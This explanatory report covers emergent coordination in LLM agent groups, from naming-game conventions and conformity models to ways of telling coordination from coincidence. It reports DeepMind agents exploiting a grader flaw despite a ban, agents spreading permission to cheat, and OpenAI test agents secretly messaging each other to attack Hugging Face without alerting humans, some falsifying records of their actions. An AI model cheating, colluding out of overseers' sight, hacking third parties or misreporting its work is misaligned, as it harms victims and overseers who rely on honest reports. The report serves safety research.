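| 1 | A invents HOLD and tells B | HOLD | HOLD | none | none |
| 2 | C invents STOP and tells D | HOLD | HOLD | STOP | STOP |
| 3 | A tells C "HOLD" | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD, STOP | STOP |
| 4 | D tells B "STOP" | HOLD | HOLD, STOP | HOLD, STOP | STOP |
| 5 | C tells B "HOLD", and they match | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD | STOP |
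| 6 | B tells D "HOLD" | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD, STOP |
| 7 | A tells D "HOLD", and they match | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD |

After round 2, each pair agrees but the group is split. The failed meetings in rounds 3 and 4 leave B and C with both labels, which makes it possible to end the split. In round 5, C happens to pick HOLD. If it had picked STOP, three of the four agents would have had only STOP on their lists, and the group would probably have settled on that instead. No agent counts how many others use HOLD or tries to make the group agree. Once every list contains only the same label, the lists can no longer change.

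### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of this game. Most groups had 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a larger group, so nothing rewarded the agents for agreeing as a group.

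Groups still settled on a single letter with each of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. So did groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The first few choices help explain why. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. An agent that switches after a mismatch carries its partner's letter into its next meeting, much as B and C carried both labels.

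Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models, so the letters were not truly interchangeable. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this. With the whole alphabet available, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose it at the start. But when the only options were Q and M, groups still favoured one letter, even though none of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference in its first choice.

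Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents responded to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, playing M and then Q, and whose latest partner played M, chooses M next 85% of the time. If M and Q are swapped throughout that history, an unbiased agent would choose Q 85% of the time, but this one does so only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, M's share rises from 51% in the first choice to 56% in the third. Agents then meet M more often, which gives them more reason to choose it. The researchers can't rule out a tiny initial preference, since 10,000 trials could miss a bias of one percentage point, but the difference between responses to mirrored histories is too large for such a preference to matter much.

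Testing one agent with an empty history would therefore not reveal which convention a group will favour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can also strengthen or override a model's existing preference, and that the effect of group size is not a steady rise or fall.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

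Once a group had settled on Q or M, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The whole group switched if there were enough of these newcomers; otherwise it kept its convention and the newcomers kept failing to match. A letter that the model favoured was harder to overturn.

In human experiments of this kind, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the models it ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% figure comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where one committed agent was enough to change the convention. The agents in those groups remembered only three rounds instead of five, which probably made the old convention easier to displace. Llama 3.1 groups that began on the weaker letter sometimes switched without any committed agents.

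A faulty or hijacked agent could therefore change a group's behaviour just by acting the same way every time. An operator could also use this effect to establish a convention it wants. But tipping points vary so widely that the operator would have to measure the threshold for its own model and convention.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the experiment may show less than it seems to. They point out that under a pruning rule in its code, agents that match keep only the matching name, which automatically makes further matches on that name more likely. They also suggest that the models recognise the game from research papers in their training data and reproduce the known result.

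To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the game's rules and asked whether the rules resembled any theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognized the rules as those of a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that everyone would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement across the group, since different pairs can settle on different names. When asked whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, the models always said one opponent. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players would "lock in" to their first success. If agents in a group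 did that, they could never all agree. In the example above, A and B would keep HOLD and C and D would keep STOP after round 2.

The reply's best evidence is that committed agents could overturn a settled convention, since a model reciting the expected ending should have kept the established letter. But this does not show that the models worked out their own strategy, because they may well have learned from texts about such games to repeat a success and copy a partner after a failure. The reply accepts this possibility.

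Even if they did, the group's convention would still be emergent, because the agents could not have learned from any text which letter their group would adopt. The objection matters more for predicting what agents do at work, because the players read in their prompt that matching earned 100 points, whereas agents sharing a folder would have to work out for themselves that a common label was useful. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that nobody has described before, though they recognise how hard it would be to invent one that is still informative about human behaviour.

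### Groups of up to 1,000 agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) also removed the points. *Science Advances* published a version of their study in August 2026. Each group began with half its agents supporting one option and half the other. The researchers gave the options meaningless names, such as k and z, and often swapped them to cancel out any preference for a letter. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. Each run ended when everyone agreed or when each agent had chosen ten times on average.

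The results depended on how strongly each model followed the majority. Let m be the lead of one option, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, k's lead is 10/50, or 0.2. For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chose k was close to

P(k) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1 and k has 60% of the group, the agent chooses k about 60% of the time, so the lead does not grow. With the same 60% share and a β of 3, the agent chooses k 77% of the time, and the lead grows with each choice. A small lead can therefore grow only when β is above 1.

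Full agreement requires a stronger force, especially in a large group. When everyone else supports k, an agent still chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β). For a β of 2, that is 1.8%, which means about one dissenter in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. The expected number of dissenters falls to one when

β = ½ × ln(N)

where N is the size of the group. This gives a threshold of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the group soon reaches full agreement. Below it, the group has to wait for all its dissenters to come round at once, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group.

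In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. β fell for most models as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group in which each model could readily agree.

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

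Models that did better on a test of general knowledge tended to have higher limits. The figures for the largest groups are less certain because they come from very few runs, with only one run behind GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people that a stable informal group can supposedly hold. But people, unlike these agents, have no list of everyone's current opinion, and they have to maintain relationships rather than just choose between two letters. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, but not that agents can already do complex work together.

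The list also makes the task easier than the naming game, where an agent sees only one partner's choice at a time. A shared board where every agent posts its opinion is more like the list, and private messages between agents are more like the naming game. An operator that shows every agent a running tally may therefore make the group agree faster, even when the majority is wrong.

The models in both studies are now at least two years old. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested newer models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. Their majority force tended to stay the same or rise slightly as the group grew, which suggests that group size alone may not prevent newer models from agreeing.

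### How cheats and whistleblowers emerged

In the naming game, every agent ends up doing the same thing. Agents running the same model can also take on different roles, as in the Google DeepMind experiment reported in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the experiment. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grading software accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

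The agents had solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used it to "solve" the other 34. This rule-breaking spread by stigmergy, because agents that looked in the library for good proofs found the fraudulent ones and copied the technique.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups by what they did.

| Role | Share of agents | Conduct |
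|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and opposed those who did |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Never learned of the flaw |

Nobody assigned these roles. The agents ran on the same model and were under the same ban, though each had a different mathematical persona. Much of the difference between their roles came from what each agent had seen. Most of the solvers that didn't know about the flaw were still working on honest proofs when the problems ran out, so their honesty was never tested. Of the 38 agents that learned of the flaw, 24 opposed its use and 14 cheated.

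The rules of the contest also pushed some agents towards cheating. Each problem was locked once an agent had solved it, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to an agent that cheated. Several of the agents that switched to cheating did so after this had happened to them repeatedly. Honest agents had less to gain as more agents cheated, whereas agents in the naming game change their letters because they are rewarded for matching.

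The roles also overlapped, since some converts both used the flaw and sent the organisers a technical description of how to fix it. An agent's willingness to report a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take part in it.

Unlike these roles, jobs such as coordinator work only if other agents accept them. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but still struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The whistleblowers had the same difficulty. They warned others and proposed fixes, but they could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and no agent had to listen to them.

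### Complaints that nobody read

Some of the mathematics agents turned to humans. The researchers had given them a feedback tool for reporting bugs and grievances, and the agents understood it as a way to reach the organisers, but nobody read the reports until after the run. One agent audited the library, warned three others privately and filed formal reports calling for the cheats to be disqualified. Another posted a public warning, reported the flaw and then left the experiment.

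These agents completed three of the four steps to a successful escalation. They noticed the problem, took it on and used a route that seemed to work, but no person was there to act. At least some of them turned to other agents and also tried to reach a human, which counts against the idea that agents with colleagues always turn to them instead of to a human. The experiment does not show that the group made reporting more likely, because it did not compare the group with single agents. The 24% figure is not the rate of escalation, because whistleblowing also included boycotts and messages to other agents.

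Even if the organisers had been watching the feedback, they would have had to respond within minutes to save most of the remaining problems. Later, they could still have taken credit away from the cheats and reopened the problems, as one agent demanded.

According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the DeepMind paper argues that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so developers should provide open channels and monitor them. The experiment supports part of this, because the agents used the same board and messages to spread the flaw and to expose it. But every agent had permission to communicate, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without permission. The German wiki is better evidence on that point.

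### How permission passes between agents

An agent can copy its peers because it takes their answers as evidence. *BenchForm*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang, tests this by giving a model reasoning problems and other agents' answers to them. In some versions, the other agents answer correctly in earlier discussions and then all give the same wrong answer. The models tended to conform, and the size of the majority and the length of the interaction both affected how much. Shehata and Li's simulated reviewers later had a similar effect on one newer model, GPT-5.4, but not on another, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

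Copying an answer may be reasonable when the other agents know more. Copying a forbidden action requires a further inference, that the action must be allowed because others are doing it. One of DeepMind's agents that switched to cheating made this inference when it saw that cheats went unpunished and concluded that the ban "now appears to be a bluff". The agent was right that the ban was not being enforced, since nobody was acting on the complaints, but it mistook the absence of punishment for permission.

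A message can also influence an agent because it reads like an order. Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models refused a malicious command from a user but carried out the same command when another agent sent it. Training agents to cooperate with their teammates may make this more likely, since most messages within a team are legitimate requests. The agent that went ahead in the July attack after another posted "GO" could have taken the word as an instruction, or as a sign that someone had already settled the question. Labelling each message with its sender's authority would help with the first problem, but an agent that trusted its colleague's judgement could still assume the question was settled, even if the label was accurate.

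Agents can also move towards each other's aims without instructing each other. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Llama 3.3 agents played a foraging game in which larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The researchers gave each agent a cautious, neutral or bold character and had it play alone, then paired it with another agent. On a scale where 9 was the riskiest place to forage, cautious agents chose 3.1 on average when alone and bold agents chose 7.2. When a cautious agent played with a bold one, the midpoint of their choices averaged 5.9, compared with the 5.1 expected if neither had changed its choices.

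Across all the pairs, the cautious partner moved further than the bold one, whereas among people the bold partner moved further. Predators caught lone cautious agents in about 15% of rounds and mixed pairs in 42%. Conformity does not fully explain the cautious agents' shift, because riskier places gave higher rewards and agents were more willing to compromise when it raised their rewards. All the agents ran on one model and had instructions to be cautious or bold, so other agents may behave differently.

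After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partners. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing were also less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame. Among agents, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. An investigator would therefore learn more from a record of who moved, and when, than from the agents' own accounts.

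### When silence becomes the norm

Conventions, roles and permission can all affect whether a group tells a human about a problem. Agents in the invoice team may copy what they see others do with doubtful invoices, whether that is sending them to the finance manager or putting them in a HOLD folder and leaving them there. Either habit can form without any agent deciding how the group should treat its overseer.

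The majority rule shows how large the effect could be. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes each model with a second number, h, for its own preference between the options. Putting h into the formula gives an illustrative model of reporting:

P(report) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m + h)]

Here m is the share of other agents that report minus the share that stay silent. If h is 0.4, an agent that sees no majority reports 69% of the time. With β at 3.75, the value that De Marzo and colleagues used to match GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, the agent almost always reports if all the others do, but only 0.12% of the time if all the others are silent. In a silent group of 100 in which each agent decides once, the chance that anyone reports is about 12%, far below the 69% for a single agent that sees no majority. In a large group, the silence would become unstable only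 if agents reported about 98% of the time when they saw no majority.

This would be a group effect that shared blind spots can't explain, since every agent is willing to report but the group's habit prevents it. De Marzo made a similar point to Öz, that individually aligned agents can settle into a harmful state simply by conforming. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* extends the point to corrigibility, the readiness to accept human correction, which a group may lack even if its members have it.

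The danger is probably smaller for real agents than in the model, where reporting is like a choice between two meaningless letters. A real agent may have reasons to report a problem that are too strong for any majority to outweigh, and DeepMind's whistleblowers spoke up while cheaters were taking the remaining problems. But reports to a person are usually private, so ten agents could have written to the finance manager while the others saw no reports and assumed that silence was the norm. Showing the team that somebody has reported a problem would correct that impression and spare the manager duplicate reports.

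An operator could also add agents that always report, as Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played one letter. The reporting agents would be useful even if there were too few to reach the tipping point, because they would still make their own reports. The habit could spread only if the other agents saw those reports.

The people who receive the reports can also pick up the group's habits. In experiments with mixed groups, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that language-model agents changed which conventions people settled on, through many small, reasonable adjustments. The resulting agreement can look much like one people reached by themselves. A finance manager who works with the invoice team every day might start to see the HOLD folder as the normal place for a forged invoice, and stop expecting anyone to tell her about it.

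## How coordination is told apart from coincidence

Copies of one model can act alike without any contact, so seeing a thousand of them do the same thing in the same hour doesn't prove that they coordinated. An observer can also miss real coordination, because agents that have divided up a job may seem to be doing unrelated work.

### Four explanations for related behaviour

Suppose two checkers in the invoice team, A and B, work through the same pile of invoices, and their behaviour is related. There are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results if someone interferes with one of the checkers.

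| Explanation | Example | What happens if someone interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Both reject round sums because they run on the same model | Changing A's decisions has no effect on B |
| One-way influence | B copies the decisions in A's notes | Changing A changes B, but changing B has no effect on A |
| Mutual adjustment | Each reads the other's notes and moves towards them | Changing either one changes the other |
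| Division of labour | A takes old suppliers and B takes new ones | If A stops, B starts to take old suppliers too |

If B ignores the old suppliers after A stops, the split may have been an accident, or the company may have assigned it. Several of these explanations can be true at once. In the naming game, for example, agents adjusted to one another, and a bias they all shared also made some letters more likely to be adopted.

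Interfering with an agent is the most direct test, but this is often impossible because the agents have already finished and only their records remain. In those cases, researchers look for statistical signs of coordination.

### What one agent's behaviour says about another's

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, then

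I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose two checkers, A and B, each reject half of the invoices. If they always agree, anyone who knows A's decision also knows B's, and the mutual information between their decisions is 1 bit. If they agree on 90% of invoices, it is 0.53 bits, and if their decisions are unrelated, it is zero.

Mutual information cannot rule out a common cause, because two copies of an agent on separate machines can share 1 bit just as easily as two that confer. It is also symmetric, so it cannot show which agent influenced the other. Adding a time delay can help with direction, since A's decisions in the morning may predict B's in the afternoon but not the other way round. Even then, B may be a slower copy reacting to the same email.

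Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that several sources give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. With two sources, redundant information is available from either one, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or, which *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) also uses. In this example, someone tosses two fair coins and records only whether they differ.

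| First coin | Second coin | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
| Tails | Heads | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |

If the first coin shows heads, the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so that coin gives 0 bits of information about it. The second coin on its own also gives 0 bits. Together the two coins determine the answer, so they give 1 bit of information, all of it synergy.

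For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, with R for redundant, U for unique and S for synergistic information, the parts add up like this:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

In the coin example, the first two totals are zero and no part can be negative, so S must be 1. In most other cases, the three equations cannot determine all four unknowns. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that ordinary information theory cannot provide a fourth equation, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, uniqueness or synergy.

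The choice of measure can considerably change the amount of synergy found. Suppose a payment goes out only if two reviewers both approve it, and each approves half of all payments at random. Together their decisions give 0.81 bits of information about whether the payment goes out, and each alone gives 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through a different measure, which counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without giving away anything about either reviewer's decision. By that measure, the same example has 0.31 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is best for every purpose.

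### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of language models. The study first appeared in October 2025, and later versions added more models and checks. The agents played a game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had designed for people. In each round, ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not send messages, see one another's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

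Agents that all think alike usually can't win. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 137 and all of them guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move up to 14, it is 140, which is too high, and they can go back and forth forever. To win, they have to behave differently from one another, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13. Human groups manage this by settling into complementary roles.

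Riedl gave each of three sets of instructions to 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain version explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third version kept the characters and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Since this instruction asks for complementary behaviour, only the particular roles the agents take on can be called emergent.

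To look for synergy, Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target and sorted the results into high and low. One test, which can be called the pair test, measured how much synergy two agents' current guesses contained about their next two guesses. Another, the group test, asked whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

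Here V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses and t is the round. If ten identical agents swing together between too high and too low, the group's current error gives 1 bit of information about its next error, and so does each agent's guess. The score is then 1 − 10 = −9, so copies that merely move together score very badly. But a negative score does not rule out synergy, because the formula can subtract the same redundant information ten times.

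Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl also calculated the scores on shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the group's total but destroyed any lasting roles. Another reordered short blocks of rounds, keeping the agents' guesses from each round together, which destroyed sequences longer than a block.

The second shuffle can't rule out a common cause, because ten agents that each react separately to "too high" will also produce a sequence that shuffling destroys. Riedl therefore also compared the agents with simulated ones that mechanically followed the midpoint strategy. Groups of these simulated agents solved the game only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

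### Synergy without success

Both tests showed evidence of synergy among the GPT-4.1 groups as a whole, but it was not strong in most individual groups. On the group test, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the positive result comes from combining all the groups. On the pair test, the pass rate was 37% for plain groups, 44% for persona groups and 18% for groups told to think about others.

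The groups told to think about others therefore showed the least synergy on the pair test, although they seemed the best organised in other ways. More of them had lasting differences between agents. They were also the only groups in which three agents' guesses together reliably helped to predict the group's next error. The best pair of the three already provided most of that information, which suggests that the agents were mainly aligned with one another rather than combined in a more complicated way.

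None of this made a significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a team needs a shared direction as well as different contributions.

Riedl then ran 100 groups per version with each of four other models.

| Model | Won, plain | Won, persona | Won, told to think about others | Group test, combined p-value |
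|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

A p-value below 0.05 is the usual sign that chance is an unlikely explanation. By that standard, two of the four models pass the group test. All four pass the pair test when their groups are combined, including Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always lost. Its agents also showed lasting differences from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, but those differences were not useful.

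Unusually, the Qwen3 agents could not reconcile the midpoint strategy with feedback that depended on agents they couldn't see, and some reasoned in circles without ever choosing a number. Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

### What a synergy score leaves open

The result for GPT-4.1 depends on how the data are processed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed the pair test and the groups told to think about others did not. When he instead corrected for the behaviour of the simulated midpoint players, only the groups told to think about others passed. Riedl prefers the second correction because it removes what agents would do if each followed the feedback on its own. But real copies of a model are less predictable than a mechanical strategy,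 so they could deviate from that strategy without coordinating. A better comparison would give real agents the feedback from another group's game, so that they received realistic cues but could not influence one another.

The tests also cover only part of what a group might do. The pair test misses synergy that exists only among three or more agents, and a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six sources. The game is artificial because it rewards the kind of complementary behaviour that the tests detect. In real work, agents can exchange messages, change tools and abandon a task.

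Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This is too narrow for emergent coordination as defined here. Once the invoice team has adopted the HOLD label, every agent's files show the same habit, so the information they carry about it is redundant, not synergistic, even though the habit spread through contact. A thousand agents that persuaded one another to do the same thing would also show little emergence by this standard.

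Synergy can also occur without coordination. The two coins have a full bit of it, though neither has ever influenced the other. Using the agents' future behaviour as the target makes such accidents less likely, but Riedl and Rosas warn that the resulting pattern still does not establish a cause. Riedl also notes that very simple systems can produce synergy. A high score is therefore no evidence that agents intended to work together or shared a goal.

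### Changing one agent and watching the others

Experiments that interfere with the agents can answer some of these questions. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) gave a model another agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and varied only that opinion. For every 10-point change, DeepSeek V4 Pro's own opinion moved 4.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8's moved 1.5. In a control, a number that wasn't attributed to any agent had almost the same effect, so the models seem to have been responding to the information rather than to the presence of another agent.

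Yang also had groups estimate facts such as how much of the Earth is covered by water, starting some groups with low estimates and others with high ones. Groups of Qwen 3.7 Max agents ended up near 71% wherever they started. Their agreement had a common cause, which was what the model already knew. Groups of DeepSeek agents stayed near the average of their starting estimates, as they would if they were adjusting to one another. Because each group agreed, agreement alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

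But influence measured between two agents may not carry over to a larger group. DeepSeek was the model most influenced by a single neighbour, yet groups of DeepSeek agents were among those that stayed divided in free-text discussions.

The clearest test of a hidden channel comes from Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes, which the instructions presented as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it did not have. The second could work out that number, 39, by adding the digits of 659838. Neither could reach the answer, 1,326, without the other's note, and no instruction mentioned other agents.

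With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When the researchers secretly gave each agent a private store that looked the same as the shared one, neither version had any successes in 50 runs. The model and the kind of task were the same, so the shared store must have made the difference.

An ordinary instruction in the agents' prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", mattered just as much. Without it, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents looked at the store while it was still empty and did not go back.

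The experiment also shows that what looks like sharing in a log can be a coincidence of names. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answer under the name "eighth_term". One then read back the other's number, noticed that it was wrong and ignored it. In some runs with GPT-5-nano, agents read another agent's note in 76 cases, but in 61 of them the reader had earlier saved something under the same name and was probably looking for its own work.

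Agents could use information in the store even when no agent had written it for others to read. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers there themselves, agents from all four models tested found and used them. An agent that benefits from a note may not know that another agent exists, and the agent that wrote it may have meant it only for itself.

### What message logs would have to show

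The same reasoning applies to the logs of a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Analysis can start with the order of messages, but one event following another is weak evidence that the first caused the second. If each of 1,000 isolated copies of an agent tries a certain trick at a random point in a ten-hour run, about 100 will try it in any given hour, so 100 attempts in the hour after an agent posts the trick would not suggest that the post had any effect. A rise to 600 would need explaining, although a simultaneous change in the agents' environment could also have caused it. The log should therefore show when each agent read the post. If the post caused the rise, agents that read it at different times should try the trick at different times.

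Simultaneous events are even harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents in two batches, which had started at different times, stopped together early on July 12. The investigators don't know why. A joint decision to withdraw would leave the same record as a technical cause that affected both batches.

Replies are better evidence of coordination if they change what the recipient does. Agents in the July incident asked named agents for specific help and gave one another assignments. An assignment alone proves little, because the recipient might have done the same work anyway. The log has to show an agent doing one thing, reading the message and then switching to another. Wijk and colleagues describe such a change on July 11, when hundreds of agents left other projects after one of them posted a working method of getting into Hugging Face's systems. These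 agents had many different tasks, so a common cause is less plausible. A common cause also makes it hard to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others.

Flaws in the records limit how precisely anyone can apply these tests. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times, which may be slightly off, so the sequence of events over hours is more reliable than the order of messages seconds apart. Some activity is missing, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions, although the cases the investigators found were small.

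The hardest requirement to meet is a comparison with agents that had no access to the channel. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the message board at some point, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Agents that never found the board would be a useful but imperfect comparison, since those that found it may have been more persistent or more likely to have an impossible task. Ideally, OpenAI would repeat the same tasks and close the channel in a random half of the runs. The investigators could not do this with the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available even to its own researchers.

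The agents' behaviour before they found the board partly fills the gap. Many were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks when they came across signs of other agents. A common cause, such as their shared training or the impossible tasks, can therefore explain why so many wanted to cheat, but it less easily explains why hundreds later dropped what they were doing to work on the same attack.

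## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Investigators found no agent that tried to tell a human.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is by Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. There was so much text that AI agents had to do most of the reading.

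### A test with tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to reach hidden data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Many of these are probably impossible, because a flaw can be real without giving anyone a way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. Both figures could be right if models sometimes reached a flag by a route the creators had not intended.

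From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off so the test would show its full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox and no direct access to the internet. But agents could install software from a shared store, and they discovered they could leave messages there in folder names.

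OpenAI's agents had used the store in a similar way before. In May, an agent in training left a note asking any other agent that had a file it was missing to upload it, and more notes followed. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6 and erased the old messages, so the July agents started with none. They may still have brought habits from training, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier store existed.

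### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

Some agents were exchanging messages by 17:00 UTC on July 8. About six hours later, an agent that didn't know about them started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away whatever the flaw produced. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it created a folder there and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and is called "the founder" below.

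Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The largest increases came later, when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, a small share of the agents in the test (no more than 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000).

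Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries from July 7 to 13 by their wording.

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About half the entries on the board shared information, and only about one in twenty was explicitly about who should do what. Like the German wiki, the board was mainly a place to pool knowledge.

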